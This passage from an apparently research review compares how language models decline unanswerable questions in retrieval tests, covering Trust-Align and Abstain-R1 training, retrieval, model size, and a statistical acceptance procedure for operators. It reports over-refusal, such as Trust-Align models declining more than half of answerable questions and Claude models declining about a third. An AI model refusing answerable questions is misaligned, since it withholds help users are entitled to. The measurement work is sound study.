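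| Model | Answerable attempted | Unanswerable declined | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | about 98% | 35.7% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 96% | 57.0% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's template | 75.9% | 75.7% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 87.7% | 1.8 |

The 3B Trust-Align model's correct refusal rate rose by more than 50 points, but the model declined over half of the questions it should have attempted. Both Trust-Align models have slightly higher correct refusal rates than Gemini 2.5 Flash (87.7%), but the difference is within the margin of error, and Gemini attempted 35 points more of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training shifted all three trained models along the trade-off between refusing and answering without improving the trade-off itself.

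There is little sign of better judgment in the answers. Trust-Align 3B had an accuracy of 52.2% on the answerable questions it attempted. Its starting model attempted more than twice as many and had an accuracy of 50.3%. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.4%. The questions the 3B model declined were not especially hard, since the 40 other configurations averaged 65.7% on them and 68.5% on all answerable questions.

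The training in Abstain-R1 did make its small model better at this task, although the model only reached a level that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already matched. With the prompt template held constant, training raised correct refusals by 12 points and lowered the attempt rate by 2.8. The separation rose from 1.4 to 1.8, more than chance would easily explain. An operator choosing among all available models should compare the trained model with the frontier, but a developer who wants to know whether a training method works should compare it with the same model before training.

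### Evidence that both rates can improve

Retrieval gives the strongest evidence, since a single search raised both the share of answerable questions attempted and the share of unanswerable ones declined in 33 of the 40 *Minecraft* configurations. With GPT-5 mini, the first rose from 76.0% to 97.6% and the second from 43.0% to 70.3%. In six of the other seven configurations, correct refusals rose and attempts fell, and in one the opposite happened. These counts include changes too small to be statistically significant.

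The best available trade-off between answering and declining was also better with one search than without retrieval. Among configurations that attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions, the best without retrieval declined 21.0% of the unanswerable ones, and the best with one search declined 83.3%. The two figures come from different models, but an operator who can choose any configuration gets the full improvement.

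Retrieval improves the input and leaves the model's judgment as it was, which limits what we can conclude from retrieval about training. But an operator deploys the search step and the model together, and retrieval shows that the combined system can raise one rate without lowering the other.

Muhamed and colleagues also give Claude 4 Sonnet as an example of a model that combines two skills, detecting when to refuse and naming the correct reason. It named the correct reason on 73.0% of the unanswerable single-passage questions, the best result of any model, and correctly answered 57.7% of the answerable ones. The Claude models declined about a third or more of the answerable questions, so this is not an example of low rates of both over-refusal and over-responsiveness. Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy fell to 36.1% on questions with several documents.

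Trust-Align has better results on the kind of test it was designed for. On ASQA, Phi-3.5-mini attempted 64.6% of the answerable questions and declined 39.3% of the unanswerable ones when its prompt included worked examples. After training, it attempted 76.6% and declined 51.5%. Both rates rose by about 12 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on assuming bell curves. Llama 3.2 1B had barely distinguished the two kinds of question, but its separation rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

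These gains came from small models that could hardly do the task at first, and such models are easier to improve than those near the frontier.

### Why results at home and elsewhere differ

Song and colleagues trained their models on questions from ASQA and two other datasets, and also tested them on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training. The *Minecraft* study also included two of their Qwen2.5 models, so those two can be compared across three tests. The ExpertQA rates below are calculated from the published answered ratios and grounded-refusal scores.

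| Model and test | Attempted: before | Attempted: after | Declined: before | Declined: after | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ASQA | 33.8% | 60.8% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 3B, ExpertQA | 79.5% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 92.1% | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| 3B, *Minecraft* | about 98% | 43.6% | 35.7% | 89.3% | 1.6 to 1.1 |
| 7B, ASQA | 97.4% | 71.5% | 17.5% | 62.1% | 1.0 to 0.9 |
| 7B, ExpertQA | 95.0% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 86.5% | 0.8 to 1.1 |
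| 7B, *Minecraft* | about 96% | 42.7% | 57.0% | 89.7% | 1.9 to 1.1 |

"Attempted" refers to answerable questions and "declined" to unanswerable ones.

The trained models behave fairly similarly on all three tests. They attempt between 37% and 72% of the answerable questions, and their separation stays near 1. The untrained models vary much more. On ASQA, the untrained 3B model was so cautious that training made it answer more. On the *Minecraft* questions, the untrained models already separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, so training could reduce their separation more.

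Separation rose for both models on ExpertQA, which also covered a new subject, so a new subject alone does not explain the poor *Minecraft* result. But ExpertQA used the same labeling method and refusal instructions as the home tests. The trained models may have learned what that labeler counts as support, which would help them on ExpertQA but not on *Minecraft*.

The *Minecraft* test also allows answers from memory, which Trust-Align trains a model not to give, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. The search found the right passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, so a model that perfectly followed a rule to answer only from the documents should have attempted about nine in ten, while Trust-Align 3B attempted fewer than half.

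The prompt is a more likely cause. Song and colleagues told their models to reply with a fixed apology if the documents had no answer. Thakur and colleagues ran Trust-Align with their own prompt, which lets the model use its own knowledge and asks it to say what other information it would need. Changing only the template raised Qwen2.5 3B's correct refusals by 40 points, so this mismatch between prompts could easily affect the results.

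The *Minecraft* passages are also longer, running to 1,500 characters, while Song and colleagues supplied passages of 100 words. The *Minecraft* questions open with a scenario that may have nothing to do with the answer. A model trained on short passages and direct questions may treat the extra text as a sign of poor evidence.

Running the Trust-Align models on the *Minecraft* questions with their original prompt would show how much of the loss comes from the prompt. Cutting the passages to 100 words would test whether their length contributes. Until someone runs these tests, an operator should treat Trust-Align's gains as evidence about systems with similar documents, labels and instructions.

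### Whether the tradeoff is inherent

The tradeoff is unavoidable for a fixed model with fixed inputs and an imperfect score, because only the threshold can change. Muhamed and colleagues go further and say that current models are forced to choose between caution and permissiveness. The retrieval results contradict that for whole systems, and the gains in Phi-3.5-mini and Abstain-R1 contradict it for trained models. But Muhamed and colleagues also call selective refusal a trainable skill, so they disagree with these results less than the word "fundamental" suggests.

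It is less clear whether refusing correctly more often makes models less accurate. Across the 40 *Minecraft* configurations, correct refusals and accuracy on answerable questions had a weak negative rank correlation of −0.28, which could be chance (p = 0.08). It strengthened to −0.33 (p = 0.04) after adjusting for release date. When Thakur and colleagues counted accuracy only on attempted questions, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.07). They conclude that the comparison shows neither that correct refusals inevitably reduce accuracy nor that they have no effect on it. A few models did well on both measures. Gemini 3 Flash had an accuracy of 76.2%, close to the highest in the study, and declined 71.3% of the unanswerable questions.

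### What size and release date predict

Larger models tend to be more accurate, but a model's size is a poor guide to whether it will decline when it should. Among 20 open-weight *Minecraft* models, accuracy rose with total parameters (rank correlation 0.60). Correct refusals were not significantly correlated with total parameters (−0.24, p = 0.31) or with active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token (+0.21, p = 0.37).

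Release date gave a similar result. It correlated weakly with correct refusals (−0.16, p = 0.42, across 27 models) but more strongly with accuracy (0.60 across the 40 configurations).

The correlation with release date depends on how the study counts premise denials. If a denial counts as declining, the correlation becomes +0.47 (p = 0.01), and newer models look better. Cohere's Command A acknowledged missing information on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the Qwen3.5 family did so on only 35.1%. When denials also count, they score 72.0% and 73.9%. An operator who reads that a new model declines more often should check whether it acknowledges missing information or denies that the thing asked about exists.

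These tests can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. With 27 models, a correlation of −0.16 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.2. All seven closed models in the study are small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

Within a model family, larger models can do better on both rates. Gemma 3 improved on both with each step from 4B to 12B to 27B. The share of answerable questions it attempted rose from 92.1% to 98.4%, and the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 56.7% to 71.3%. Qwen3 did not improve consistently with size. With thinking off, the 8B version declined 35.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% for the 4B version.

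Muhamed and colleagues found the same inconsistency on single passages. From 8B to 70B, Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy roughly tripled while its answer accuracy fell slightly. Qwen 1.5's answer accuracy rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4B and 7B, but its refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72B. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet think for up to 4,096 tokens raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point. The refusal scores leave out refusals that gave the wrong reason. An operator can reasonably buy a bigger or newer model to get more accurate answers, but has to measure its refusals separately.

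### An acceptance procedure

An operator can use the following procedure for a new model, prompt, search setting or fine-tuned version.

1. Before testing, write down the rule for answerable questions, the lowest acceptable attempt rate and the largest loss of attempts that would be tolerable, such as 3 points. Decide how to count hedges and premise denials.
2. Run the old and new systems on the same labeled questions, which neither system's developers have used for training or tuning. The *Minecraft* test's 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions are a sensible size. Use the documents and prompts planned for deployment, and have people check a sample of the labels and classified responses.
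3. Compare the systems question by question. This is more sensitive than comparing two separate percentages, because both systems face the same easy and hard cases.
4. If the new system declines more questions of both kinds, make the old one stricter with a gate or a firmer prompt until the two attempt the same share of answerable questions. Choose that setting on separate questions, then compare correct refusals again.
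5. Compare the accuracy of the two systems' answers at equal coverage.
6. Repeat the test on a second set with different subjects or differently worded questions, to catch gains that depend on one dataset.

For step 3, let *g* be the number of questions on which only the new system made the correct decision, and *l* the number on which only the old one did. On *n* questions, the change in the rate and its approximate 95% interval are

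(*g* − *l*)/*n* ± 1.96√(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*)/*n*

Suppose that, of 300 unanswerable questions, the new system declines 40 that the old one attempts, and the old one declines 20 that the new one attempts. Correct refusals rise by 6.7 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 11.7. Under the exact McNemar test, which Thakur and colleagues use for their paired comparisons, a fair coin would split these 60 cases at least this unevenly about 1% of the time. Suppose also that, of 700 answerable questions, the new system attempts 12 that the old one declines, and declines 18 that the old one attempts. The attempt rate changes by −0.9 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 0.7. Because the interval includes a loss of 2.4 points, the new system passes if the operator tolerates a loss of 3 points, but not if the limit is 2.

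| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The attempt rate is below the minimum | Reject, or lower the threshold and test again |
| Correct refusals rise, the interval excludes zero, and the loss of attempts stays within the limit | Accept as a better model if accuracy at equal coverage is no worse |
| Attempts fall by more than the limit, but the new system is still clearly ahead once both attempt the same share | Accept as a better model after lowering its threshold |
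| The lead disappears once both systems attempt the same share | Treat it as a more cautious setting, and keep the old model with a higher threshold if that is cheaper |
| The gain appears on only one of the two test sets | Accept only for questions and documents like those in that set |
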